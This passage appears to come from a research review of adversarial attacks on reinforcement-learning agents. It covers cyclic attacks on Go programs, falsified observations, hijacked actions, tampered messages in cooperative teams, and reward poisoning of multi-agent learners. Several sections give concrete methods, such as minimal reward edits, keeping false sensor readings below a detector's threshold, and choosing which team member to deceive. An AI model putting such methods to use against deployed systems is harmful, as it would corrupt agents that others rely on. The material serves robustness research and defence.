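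The attacker is otherwise poor at Go and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues look for a weak attacker like this because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would reveal no particular flaw. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played.

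### Repairs that held until the next attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the attack won none of 50 games against the resulting networks, even with KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

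In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, a victim and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds, each against the other's latest version. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why the program misjudged large rings.

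| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same network | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, network of May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
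| The same network | The same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same network | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which training started. Wang and colleagues had put the original attacker's share at 14% instead of 10%. The transformer's figure is high because the transformer had little training. Adapting the existing attacker to it took less compute than training the transformer.

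Every defence gave some protection. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and Tseng and colleagues report that the defences made successful attacks harder. The nine-round victim gained protection but became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the undefended network it started from.

In each round that victim soon learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. The next attacker usually found another version of the ring, which differed in size or in the arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variations equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular traps without learning the general idea behind them.

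In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

A low win rate for an attacker does not prove that a defence has worked, since a better attacker may exist. The attacker did poorly in three of the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to attackers getting stuck during training rather than to better defences, because the final attacker also beat the victims from those rounds. They think a Go program might become fully robust by training against a large enough variety of attacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them.

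### Better attackers, and attackers outside the game

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, the researchers trained an attacker with each, and GPT-4o picked the best as the basis for the next round. The final reward for Sumo Humans included points for unbalancing the victim. A second stage gave the attacker extra rewards for disrupting the victim at moments when a mistake would do the victim the most harm.

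The new method succeeded in 65% of games in Sumo Humans, 85% in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend, compared with 37%, 51% and 68% when Jiang and colleagues ran Gleave's method. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because Gleave's attacker originally won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The new method also did better in three driving simulations. In one, it caused failures in 60% of attempts to merge onto a motorway, compared with 33% for the older method.

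Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that had no part in the victim's task and did not know its reward. The attackers were neutral units in battles in the video game StarCraft II and extra cars on simulated roads. They earned rewards when the victim took damage or its task was delayed, and they could see only part of their surroundings at each step. A second network, trained on the outcomes of finished games, estimated those rewards from what the attackers could see.

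| Task | Victim's win rate without the attack | Victim's win rate with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft: one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft: eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft: mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at a junction | 72% | 28% |

These are large effects for agents that never enter the fight, but the comparison has no condition in which the same bystanders stand still. It therefore cannot separate the effect of their behaviour from the effect of their being in the way. The table includes both single agents and teams as victims, but it does not show which kind is more vulnerable because they face different tasks.

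Defences have moved towards training against many opponents instead of one. *DiffFP* (2025), which develops one such method, notes that populations of opponents take more computation to train and bring diminishing returns as they grow. In cooperative games, an agent whose goal is to lower its partner's score can sabotage the shared task, which teaches the partner little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes a method that prevents this sabotage and reports that the resulting agents cope better with unfamiliar partners.

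*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language-model defenders improved fastest, and ended up most robust on held-out tests, when the attackers learned alongside them. Held-out tests are less demanding than a new attacker trained against the finished defender, and attackers trained that way defeated the repairs to KataGo.

### Unfamiliar inputs or an adaptive opponent?

Gleave's keynote talk, *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, presented the Go failures as vulnerabilities to multi-agent attack. They might instead be ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs, which any learned policy can have and which the attacker's search happened to find. To choose between these interpretations, it helps to separate two ways an opponent can adapt. It can try many behaviours against the victim during training and keep what works, and it can also react during a game to what the victim has just done.

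An opponent's adaptation during training matters. The random and motionless blockers, which did not adapt, almost never won, while retrained attackers repeatedly beat repaired victims. But any search for a harmful input adapts to the target, even when the environment contains no other agent. Random noise also rarely fools an image classifier, and this doesn't show that the classifier's weakness comes from interacting with other agents.

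The cycle of repair and renewed attack also occurs without an opponent. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attacks that falsify a humanoid robot's sensor readings or inject motor commands. They disrupted 30 of 40 runs when the robot was undefended. Defences and attacks then improved in turn, and one later attack kept its false readings just below the defence's detection threshold. The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had worked on the undefended robot.

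*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports forgetting similar to the runner's in a wind farm controller. Under one schedule of repeated training against false sensor readings, the controller forgot how to operate normally after the eighth round.

The term "adversarial policies" no longer refers only to multi-agent attacks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also uses it for attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements.

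Researchers can demonstrate the underlying weakness in Go programs without an opponent, by setting up the stones themselves. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program misjudges ring positions even on 11-by-11 boards. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone, and found that the difference strongly affected activity in a few parts of KataGo's network. Training against the attack changed activity in the same parts. KataGo therefore misjudges certain positions regardless of who placed the stones.

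Two other methods find failures without training an opponent. According to Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen stones to the board. Wang and colleagues object that such a position is unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a trained multi-agent policy does badly.

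As the objection to Lan's method suggests, the opponent's role in Go is to steer KataGo, through legal moves, into ring positions that rarely arise in normal play. A fixed list of moves would soon become illegal or useless as KataGo's replies changed the board, so the attacker has to react, though it does not necessarily have to learn. One of Wang and colleagues' simple scripts won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo, but none of them worked well against the patched version.

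For the robots, nobody knows whether it matters that the attacker reacts to the victim. An attacker that wins by kneeling in the middle of the ring looks much like a fixed obstacle, but it may be making small adjustments that upset the victim's balance. The results with the masked runner cannot show which is true, because the runner could not see the attacker at all, and neither can those with the random blocker, which differed from the attacker in both posture and timing.

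Gleave and colleagues did not run a replay control, in which the victim faces a recording of the attacker's movements that does not respond to the victim. If the victim still fell, it would be vulnerable to a particular sequence of observations, and the second agent would only have been a way to find that weakness. If it stayed upright, the attacker's reactions would matter, though a single-agent environment can still include a fixed rule for reacting.

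On present evidence, the first interpretation better explains the weakness behind the Go failures, but exploiting that weakness in a real game requires an opponent that reacts. The robot results fit either interpretation, although they rule out the simplest version of the first, in which any unfamiliar opponent would be enough to cause a failure.

Other agents may also be responsible for the weakness through their role in training. After the transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause of the ring problem. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to build the trap or to escape it. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of strategies, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, but they did not test either in Go. If a program trained in one of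 these ways judged ring positions correctly, that would be good evidence that self-play was the cause.

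## How does attacking one member or one message harm a cooperating team?

An attack on one member can make a whole team fail, even if the attacker never touches the others. The team loses that member's work, and the teammates may also respond badly to what it does. Researchers have attacked trained teams through a member's observations, its actions and the messages it receives. None of the main experiments also attacked a single controller with the same sensors and motors, so they do not show that a team loses more than a single controller would. Only the message attacks use a channel that a single controller lacks.

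### One member's observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier study of this kind when they wrote *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of StarCraft II battles in which each unit has its own policy and sees only what is near it. Their team of five, trained with QMIX, fought five enemies of the same types. QMIX combines the members' separate estimates of future reward into one team estimate during training, but in battle each member uses only its own. The attacker could falsify the observations of one fixed unit, each consisting of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

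The researchers first trained a policy to pick the actions for that unit that would cost the team the most reward. Since the other four policies were frozen, this was an ordinary single-agent problem. At each step of a battle, they then searched for a false observation that would make the unit's own policy choose the harmful action. The search altered two numbers at a time and tried larger changes only when small ones failed. The changes added up to 8.3 on average. The team's reward fell from the maximum of 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

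The attacked unit typically walked away at the start and hid until its teammates were almost defeated, then approached the enemy and died too. Lin and colleagues also made the unit act at random. The team then won 3.4% of battles and earned a reward of 11.1, a loss more than four-fifths as large as the attack's. Most of the damage may therefore come from losing one of five units in an evenly matched battle. Removing the unit from the battle would test this, because a unit that acts at random can also mislead its teammates.

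Lin and colleagues suggest that learning to cooperate makes a team more vulnerable to the failure of one member. A plausible reason is that QMIX's estimate of the team's reward assumes every member takes its best action. The estimate becomes inaccurate when one does not, so the members may have learned little about coping with a teammate that fails. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that units with falsified observations behaved fairly normally but failed to cooperate. Teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, withstood this attack better than QMIX teams, although the members' networks had the same design in both. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the extra networks used only in training.

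Later attacks select which unit to deceive at each step. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much reward the team would lose for different combinations of units and wrong actions, then deceive the one or two units whose wrong actions would lose the most. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, train a policy to choose the unit and the wrong action. Because the attacker cannot see inside the team's networks, the attacker trains imitations of the team's members and uses them to design the false observations.

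| Team, trained with QMIX | Attack | Units deceived per step | Change to each observation | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team of five | Lin and colleagues | One, always the same | 8.3 in total, on average | 20 → 9.4 | 98.9% → 0% |
| Mixed team of five | Zhou and Liu | One | At most 0.1 per number | 19.7 → 16.9 | 97% → 52% |
| Mixed team of five | Zhou and Liu | Two | At most 0.1 per number | 19.7 → 13.8 | 97% → 10% |
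| Eight marines | Zhou and Liu | One | At most 0.1 per number | 19.7 → 18.9 | 97% → 84% |
| Eight marines | Zhou and Liu | Two | At most 0.1 per number | 19.7 → 14.2 | 97% → 29% |
| Eight marines | Chen and colleagues | One | Largest change 0.12, on average | 20 → 9.6 | 100% → 0% |
| 27 marines against 30 | Chen and colleagues | One | Largest change 0.19, on average | 19.2 → 13.9 | 94% → 28% |

Zhou and Liu's figures come from only 32 battles each, so small differences between them mean little. Random errors of the same size hardly affected their QMIX teams. For the eight marines, deceiving a second unit reduced the reward about five times as much as deceiving the first. A team can therefore tolerate one faulty member but collapse with two, and a test that attacks only one member would miss this.

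The budgets are hard to compare. Changing all 96 numbers by 0.1 would add up to 9.6, slightly more than the average total change in Lin's attack, yet Zhou and Liu's attack on one unit left the team of five with about half its wins. This may be partly because Lin's attack could make large changes to a few numbers. For the eight marines, Zhou and Liu's 0.1 is a strict limit, while Chen's 0.12 is an average that allows larger changes at important moments. Chen's attacker also had more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because during training it could directly control the chosen unit's actions and learn from the team's reward.

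Under Chen's attack, the team of 27 marines kept more of its wins than the team of 8. The attacker controlled one marine in each team, so it controlled a much smaller share of the larger team.

A single controller of the five units could check each report against the others, but a false report that passed this check could misdirect all five. These experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

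### One member's actions

An attacker who fully controls a team member does not need to deceive it. In 2022, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues tested such attacks on three tasks in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In cooperative navigation, three agents should each cover a different landmark. In physical deception, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is the target. Both teams were trained with MADDPG. The third task was a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines, one of which was trained with QMIX.

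One attack overrides a team member when that member strongly prefers one action to the others. When the attacker controlled one member throughout, the team's reward fell by about 33% in navigation, 85% to 87% in physical deception and 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. The ranges cover an attacker who knew the team's policies and one who had to infer them by watching. When an attacker who knew the policies used the attack on only a quarter of the steps, the marines' win rate in StarCraft fell from 95.5% to 18%.

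The navigation task gives the clearest evidence that the harm spreads to agents that weren't attacked. Without an attack, the team of three covered 1.61 landmarks on average. If the agents contribute equally, two of them alone should cover about 1.07. When the third acted at random throughout, the team covered 0.50, so the other two seem to have lost more than half their effectiveness. This estimate is rough because it ignores times when two agents share a landmark, and the third agent may have got in the others' way.

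Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to mislead teammates by choosing the actions that most change the other agents' action probabilities. In one recorded run, the hijacked agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another one. The teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the run. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the steps, this attack reduced coverage to 1.01 landmarks and random actions reduced it to 1.31, so misleading the teammates doubled the loss. When the attacker controlled every step, the two attacks did almost equal damage.

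The error spread differently in the other tasks. In StarCraft, the hijacked marine usually fled until its teammates were dead, but sometimes it lured one of them into starting the fight and then ran. In physical deception, the hijacked agent left the decoy landmark while its teammate stayed at the target, which could reveal the target to the opponent.

*Adversarial minority influence*, an attack that Li, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, also takes over one fixed member. It chooses actions using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method, it reduced the reward of the eight marines from 20 to 13.3 and their win rate from 100% to 25%. Chen and colleagues' own method, which falsifies observations, did more damage, but it could switch to a different unit at every step.

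An attacker can choose which member of a team to attack as well as when. Liu and colleagues argue that this gives teams a much larger attack surface than single agents, but someone attacking a single controller of three bodies can also choose which body to attack and when. Having more choices also makes the best attack harder to find, and the number of choices does not measure how much damage that attack would do.

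A single controller may be better at detecting a hijacked body because it can compare each body's behaviour with the command it sent. A separate teammate sees only the behaviour and has to infer whether it was intended. To measure this advantage, researchers would have to hijack the same body under both kinds of control.

### Messages between members

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues alter the messages that reach one agent at a time. The attacker knows every network in the team and calculates how strongly a small change to each message would push the receiver towards a worse action. It selects the messages with the strongest effects and adds up those effects for each agent. It then attacks the agent with the largest total, but only when that total is above a threshold. Each message is a list of numbers, and the altered list can be at most a straight-line distance of 1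 from the original.

The largest effect came in a simulation of up to 20 cars at four junctions. Each car can only stop or go, sees a short distance, and receives the other cars' observations as messages. A false message makes one car drive on at the wrong moment, and that car can then hit another that received only true messages. The table compares ways for the attacker to choose which car to attack and when, with attacks on about half of the steps.

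| How the attacker chooses the moment and the car | Attacked steps on which the car's action changed | Collisions per run | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| High ratio of the best action's value to the worst's | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |
| High value of the best action | 100% | 2.83 | −58.0 |
| Large difference in value between the best and worst actions | 96% | 15.23 | −188.7 |
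| Standen's method, aiming for the worst action | 99% | 18.03 | −218.4 |

The attack in the second row changed the car's action every time but did almost no harm, because it came when the wrong action hardly mattered. Attack success rate can therefore be a very poor measure of damage if success is defined as changing an action.

The choice of message mattered little in this task. Standen's method did slightly more damage with random messages than with chosen ones, reducing the reward to −227.7. A version that aimed for any change of action, instead of the worst action, reduced it only to about −31. Since each car has only two actions, both versions aimed for the same mistake, so the difference probably came from which cars and moments they chose. Choosing messages carefully did help the attack in another task, where three predators chase prey. The team's reward fell from 35.6 to 17.1 with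 chosen messages and to 20.8 with random ones. Standen and colleagues report that their method was best in half of the scenarios, and that in those it improved on the alternatives by an average of 42%.

The attacks had much less effect on teams that had learned their own messages with an algorithm called RIAL. In the large junction task, the worst attack reduced the reward from −25.8 to −32.8. One reason may be that the attacker could change each number in a message by at most 1. RIAL's messages here were pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so turning one valid message into another means changing a number by 2. The cars may also have relied very little on the messages. Cutting the messages off completely would show how much the cars needed them.

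When three agents had to meet at a landmark, most attacks on about a quarter of the steps raised the observation-sharing team's reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues conclude that this team was less well trained than they had assumed, since a wrong action can't improve on an optimal policy. Damage measured on such a team therefore reflects both the attack and the team's own mistakes.

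*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that share the intermediate outputs of their networks. An altered message that looked no different from a normal one could severely reduce performance, but the effect weakened as more honest agents took part. This is further evidence that a larger team can be safer when the attacker controls a fixed number of members or messages.

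A single controller of all 20 cars would need the readings that the cars share. If it received them by radio, the cars' messages would not add a new channel for attack. The team would then have one weakness that a single controller lacks, which is that an attacker can give different cars different versions of the same reading.

### Disagreement as a target

Teammates often coordinate by relying on each other to understand a situation in the same way. An attacker can target this shared understanding itself, particularly when each teammate has private information. Suppose two robots each know only the weight of their own load. They have learned that a robot that pauses at a crossing has a heavy load, and that the other should give way to it from then on. If robot A pauses but an attacker hides the pause from robot B, B does not know to give way.

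At the next crossing the attacker does nothing, and both robots see everything correctly. Robot A drives on because it expects B to give way, but B also drives on because it thinks A's load is light, and they collide. A single controller would know both loads and would not need the convention. An attacker could corrupt the controller's memory, but both robots would then act on the same false belief.

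The *Misalign* attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) directly targets the agreement between agents' observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. In a StarCraft battle, for example, it could make units see different enemies as the weakest, so that they no longer fire at the same one. The attacker does not need to know the agents' actions, rewards or networks, and 1,000 recorded steps were enough to train an effective attack.

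The researchers tested 22 tasks, including one in which agents collect food on a grid. In one version of this task, the agents can pick up food only if they all act on it at the same time. With three agents that each saw the whole grid, changes of up to 0.2 per reading made runs 52% longer in the ordinary version and 104% longer in the joint-action version, as we would expect if the attack worked by breaking coordination. Larger changes made runs up to 286% longer. Such delays could matter even if the team eventually finishes, because longer runs use more energy and computing power.

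A simpler attack gives better evidence that disagreement matters. The *Hadamard* attack adds a fixed amount to some readings and subtracts it from others, without using the observations to decide which. Each agent gets a different pattern, and the patterns are orthogonal. The comparison attacks included random patterns of the same size and noise that drifted towards the same upward shift for every agent. The Hadamard attack did more damage than the strongest of these in the food and warehouse tasks, but often not in StarCraft. A closer test would compare it with an attack that shows every agent the same false picture, with changes of the same size.

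Misalign stayed strong only when it reached at least half of the agents, so it needs more access than attacks on one member. In the tasks where every agent sees the whole grid, a single controller would have only one view, so an attacker could not create disagreement between views. But the same false readings could still mislead the controller in other ways, so the results do not show that a team loses more than a single controller would.

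### Averages over many neighbours

Attackers can also target averages. In very large teams, *mean-field* methods simplify learning by giving each agent the average behaviour of its neighbours instead of each neighbour's action. Averaging removes random errors that differ between neighbours, but not a small error they all share.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a north and a south corridor (the figures are invented). Each of its 100 neighbours reports how many seconds longer the north corridor takes, and the robot goes south if the average is above zero. The north corridor is one second faster, so the reports should average −1. Individual reports have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, but if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.5 seconds, and the robot chooses the slower corridor about 2% of the time.

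An attacker now adds two seconds to every report. No single report looks suspicious, because reports usually vary by much more than two seconds. But the expected average rises from −1 to 1, and the robot chooses the slower corridor about 98% of the time. A robot with one neighbour would choose the slower corridor 42% of the time without the attack and 58% with it. Having more neighbours therefore makes the robot much more reliable in normal conditions but much less reliable under this attack.

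An attacker who could alter only one of the 100 reports would have to add 200 seconds to it for the same effect. The robot could easily defend against that by using the median, the middle value, instead of the average. The median gives no protection when the attacker adds two seconds to every report, because it also rises by two seconds. The robot would then need independent evidence, such as its own record of how long the corridors take.

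When an agent averages its neighbours' messages, the effect of team size depends on how the threat model limits the attacker's changes. If the attacker can change every message by a small amount, adding neighbours doesn't reduce the largest possible error in the average. If the limit applies to the total change across all messages, the largest possible error is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours.

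A single controller that averages 100 sensors has the same weakness. A team may be harmed more if all 100 robots rely on the same reports and nearly all of them choose the same corridor and jam it. A single controller could send half of them down another corridor, but it would have to be designed or trained to do so. Zhou and Liu had earlier proposed a way to train mean-field learners to withstand falsified states, but attacks that shift the average need separate tests.

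### What defences achieve and cost

The usual defence is to attack the team during training, which makes training longer. In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023), ordinary QMIX teams trained for 205,000 steps, while teams hardened this way trained for 405,000.

The protection can be very small. Chen and colleagues tested teams trained with ROMANCE, a method by Yuan and colleagues that exposes a team to many different attackers during training. In the six StarCraft and football tasks that have a win rate, this training lowered the team's win rate by 2 to 10 percentage points when there was no attack. Under Chen's attack, the hardened teams' win rates were at most 2 percentage points higher than those of ordinary teams, and in four of the tasks both kinds of team lost every game. Under Lin's older attack, which always targets the same member, the hardened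 teams did slightly better in four tasks and slightly worse in two. These results do not show a defence gap, because nobody hardened and attacked a single controller for comparison.

A team might instead try to detect a member that behaves strangely. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that predicts each agent's actions and flags unlikely ones. They scored it with F1, which is 1 if the detector catches every case without false alarms. The detector scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against adversarial minority influence, and between 0.36 and 0.71 against Chen's attack. The lowest score came from the team of 27 marines, although that team had kept more of its wins than the smaller team.

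After detecting a suspect, the team must still decide whether to exclude it. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent may behave oddly just because it can see and hear so little of its surroundings. Excluding an honest member deprives the team of that member's work, which is much of what the attacker wanted.

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the outcome. Standen and colleagues cite work by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023) on certified protection against false messages. One way to get such a guarantee is to make a separate decision from each small group of messages and then take the most common one. Suppose a car receives nine messages, of which an attacker controls at most two, and makes a decision from each possible pair. At least 21 of the 36 pairs contain no false message. If all of those pairs lead the car to stop, it will stop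 whatever the remaining pairs indicate.

This protection requires the car to run its network 36 times per step, and each decision uses only two of the nine messages. Groups of three would give each decision more information, but only 35 of the 84 groups would be free of false messages, so the attacker could outvote them. The protection is also not guaranteed when the honest pairs disagree, because the attacker's votes may then decide the result. Because the proof assumes that most messages are honest, it does not cover an attacker who changes all nine slightly.

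## Is training easier to corrupt when several agents learn together?

Joint training has at least one weakness that single-agent training lacks. When agents learn by averaging their estimates with their neighbours', one dishonest agent can replace the whole group's goal with its own. But attackers who alter rewards or actions from outside face much the same limits against several learners as against one, and sometimes have to do more work.

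### Poisoning one learner's rewards

An attacker who poisons training often has a *target policy*, the behaviour it wants the agent to learn. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version of this attack on a single agent. The attacker changes the true rewards R₀ to R by solving this problem:

minimise ‖R − R₀‖ subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

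Here ‖R − R₀‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The term ρ(π) is the return of policy π under the altered rewards, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1, and ε is the margin by which the target must win.

In an invented example, a delivery robot earns 5 points in the left corridor and 3 in the right one, and an attacker wants the right corridor to appear better by 0.5 points. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the left reward the robot sees to 3.75 and raises the right one to 4.25. The robot then learns to go right, where it actually earns 3 points.

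A single learner can partly defend itself, because the attack that changes the rewards least is detectable. If the robot knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.5, a gap of exactly 0.5 between the two corridors' rewards is suspicious. The true rewards must then be 3.75 + x on the left and 4.25 − x on the right, for some x of zero or more. Choosing a corridor by coin toss earns 4 on average whatever x is. In this example, that is better than the 3 on the right but worse than the 5 on the left.

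Banihashem and colleagues find such policies for larger problems. In a four-state example, their defended agent did better than the attacker's target policy but scored only 0.03 under the true rewards, compared with 0.34 for the best policy. They also show that in some environments the defence can leave the agent worse off than the attack alone.

### Making the target an equilibrium

When several agents learn together, the best action for one can depend on what the others do. The attacker therefore has to make the target behavior an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by being the only one to abandon it. Even then, the agents may settle on a different equilibrium.

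Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making every target action *dominant*, meaning it is the learner's best action whatever the others do. Their learners are *offline*, so each learns its own policy only from a shared, fixed record of past play. The attacker edits the rewards in that record before training, and needs to assume only that learners never choose an action that another action always beats.

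Wu and colleagues illustrate the attack with two learners that each have two actions. Each pair of numbers lists learner 1's reward, then learner 2's.

| | Learner 2 takes action 1 | Learner 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 takes action 1 | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Learner 1 takes action 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The attacker wants both learners to take action 1. If learner 2 takes action 1, learner 1 earns 3 from action 1 and 2 from action 2. If learner 2 takes action 2, learner 1 earns 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Action 1 is better by one point either way, and the same is true for learner 2. Action 1 is therefore already dominant for both learners, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

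An attacker who treats each learner as a separate single-agent problem ignores the partner's action. The attacker sees that action 1 earns 3 or 1 points and action 2 earns 2 or 0, so which action looks better depends on how often each reward appears. Suppose both learners took action 1 in 10 of 100 recorded rounds, both took action 2 in another 10, and each mixed pair occurred 40 times. Action 1 then averages 1.4 points for each learner and action 2 averages 1.6. To reverse that order, the attacker has to change each learner's rewards by more than 10 points in total.

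Wu and colleagues compare two ways of attacking the same pair of learners and conclude that a joint attack can be "significantly cheaper than separate single-agent attacks". This does not show that a pair of learners is easier to attack than one learner doing both jobs, although *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, repeats the finding as a contrast with single-agent settings.

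Whether an attacker can succeed without changing anything also depends on what information the learners use. Wu and colleagues assume that each learner sees everyone's actions and its own rewards. If the learners ignored each other's actions, both would choose action 2 based on the 100 rounds above, and an attacker who had changed nothing would fail.

### The linear program and its costs

For a one-step game, Wu and colleagues find the cheapest attack by solving this problem:

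minimise the sum of |r† − r⁰| over all recorded rewards

subject to R†ᵢ(target action, others' actions) ≥ R†ᵢ(any other action, others' actions) + ι

Here r⁰ and r† are the original and altered rewards, R†ᵢ is learner i's average altered reward for a joint action, and ι is the margin. The constraint must hold for every learner and every combination of the others' actions. Altered rewards must also stay between −b and b. Because the constraints are linear and the objective is a sum of absolute values, this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently. A solution always exists if ι is at most 2b, since the attacker can give every target action a reward of b and every other action a reward of −b.

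Cautious learners allow for the uncertainty in a small sample. To make them choose the target action, the attacker must raise its lowest plausible reward above the highest plausible reward for any other action. In games with several steps, uncertainty about later rewards adds to uncertainty about earlier ones, so the attacker works backwards from the last step, but the problem is still a linear program.

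Wu and colleagues' formula gives the number of examples of each joint action that the record must contain to guarantee that an attack exists. For two learners with two actions each, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that number is 20. For a ten-step game with one state, it is about 900 at every step. The attacker may succeed with fewer, but cautious learners can be hard to poison when the record contains few examples.

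The attack also needs *full coverage*, meaning that every joint action appears in the record for every state and step, because the attacker can only edit rewards that exist. Wu and colleagues prove that if one combination is missing, some learners cannot be poisoned this way. Ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions per state, so a record of a large team may well have gaps. A single controller making the same ten choices has the same number of combinations to cover.

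How much an attacker must change the rewards depends mainly on how far each target action is from being dominant. For each learner and each combination of the others' actions, Wu and colleagues measure how much the target action's reward would have to rise to beat the best alternative by the margin. In a one-step game, the smallest total change that works is roughly the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the number of times the corresponding joint action appears.

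At worst, this sum grows exponentially with the number of learners. Suppose ten learners have two actions each, every learner earns −1 for its target action and 1 for the other, and the record contains every joint action once. The attacker must close a gap of 2 for each learner and each of the 512 combinations of the others' actions. The total change to the rewards is therefore at least 10 × 512 × 2 = 10,240, the same as flipping half of all recorded rewards between −1 and 1.

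### A team against one controller

Wu and colleagues do not poison a single controller for comparison, but their examples are simple enough to work out how much an attacker would have to change the rewards. Suppose one controller chooses all the actions and maximises the total reward. In the ten-learner game, the best joint action earns a total of 10 and the attacker's target earns −10. The attacker only has to close this gap, which takes a total change of just over 20, about one five-hundredth of the change needed to poison the ten learners.

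With a total reward change of about 20, the attacker could also make the target an ordinary equilibrium for the ten learners, changing only the rewards for cases where at most one learner deviates. But the joint action in which every learner avoids its target would still be an equilibrium, and the learners might choose that one. Most of the 10,240 is therefore needed to ensure that the learners choose the target.

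If the attacker instead wants both learners in the two-learner game to take action 2, they are easier to poison than a single controller. Suppose that each joint action appears once in the record and the margin is 0.1. Each learner prefers action 1 by one point, whatever its partner does. Reversing two preferences for each of two learners takes changes totaling 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 points. For a single controller, the best joint action has a total reward of 6 and the target has 0, so poisoning it takes changes totaling 6.1 points.

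The pair is easier to poison because each learner ignores how its choice affects its partner. Taking action 1 instead of action 2 gains a learner one point and its partner two, but the attacker has to overcome only the learner's own one-point gain. If both learners received the total as a shared reward, the attack would require 6.2, slightly more than for the single controller. The difference therefore comes from the learners' separate rewards, not from dividing the task between them.

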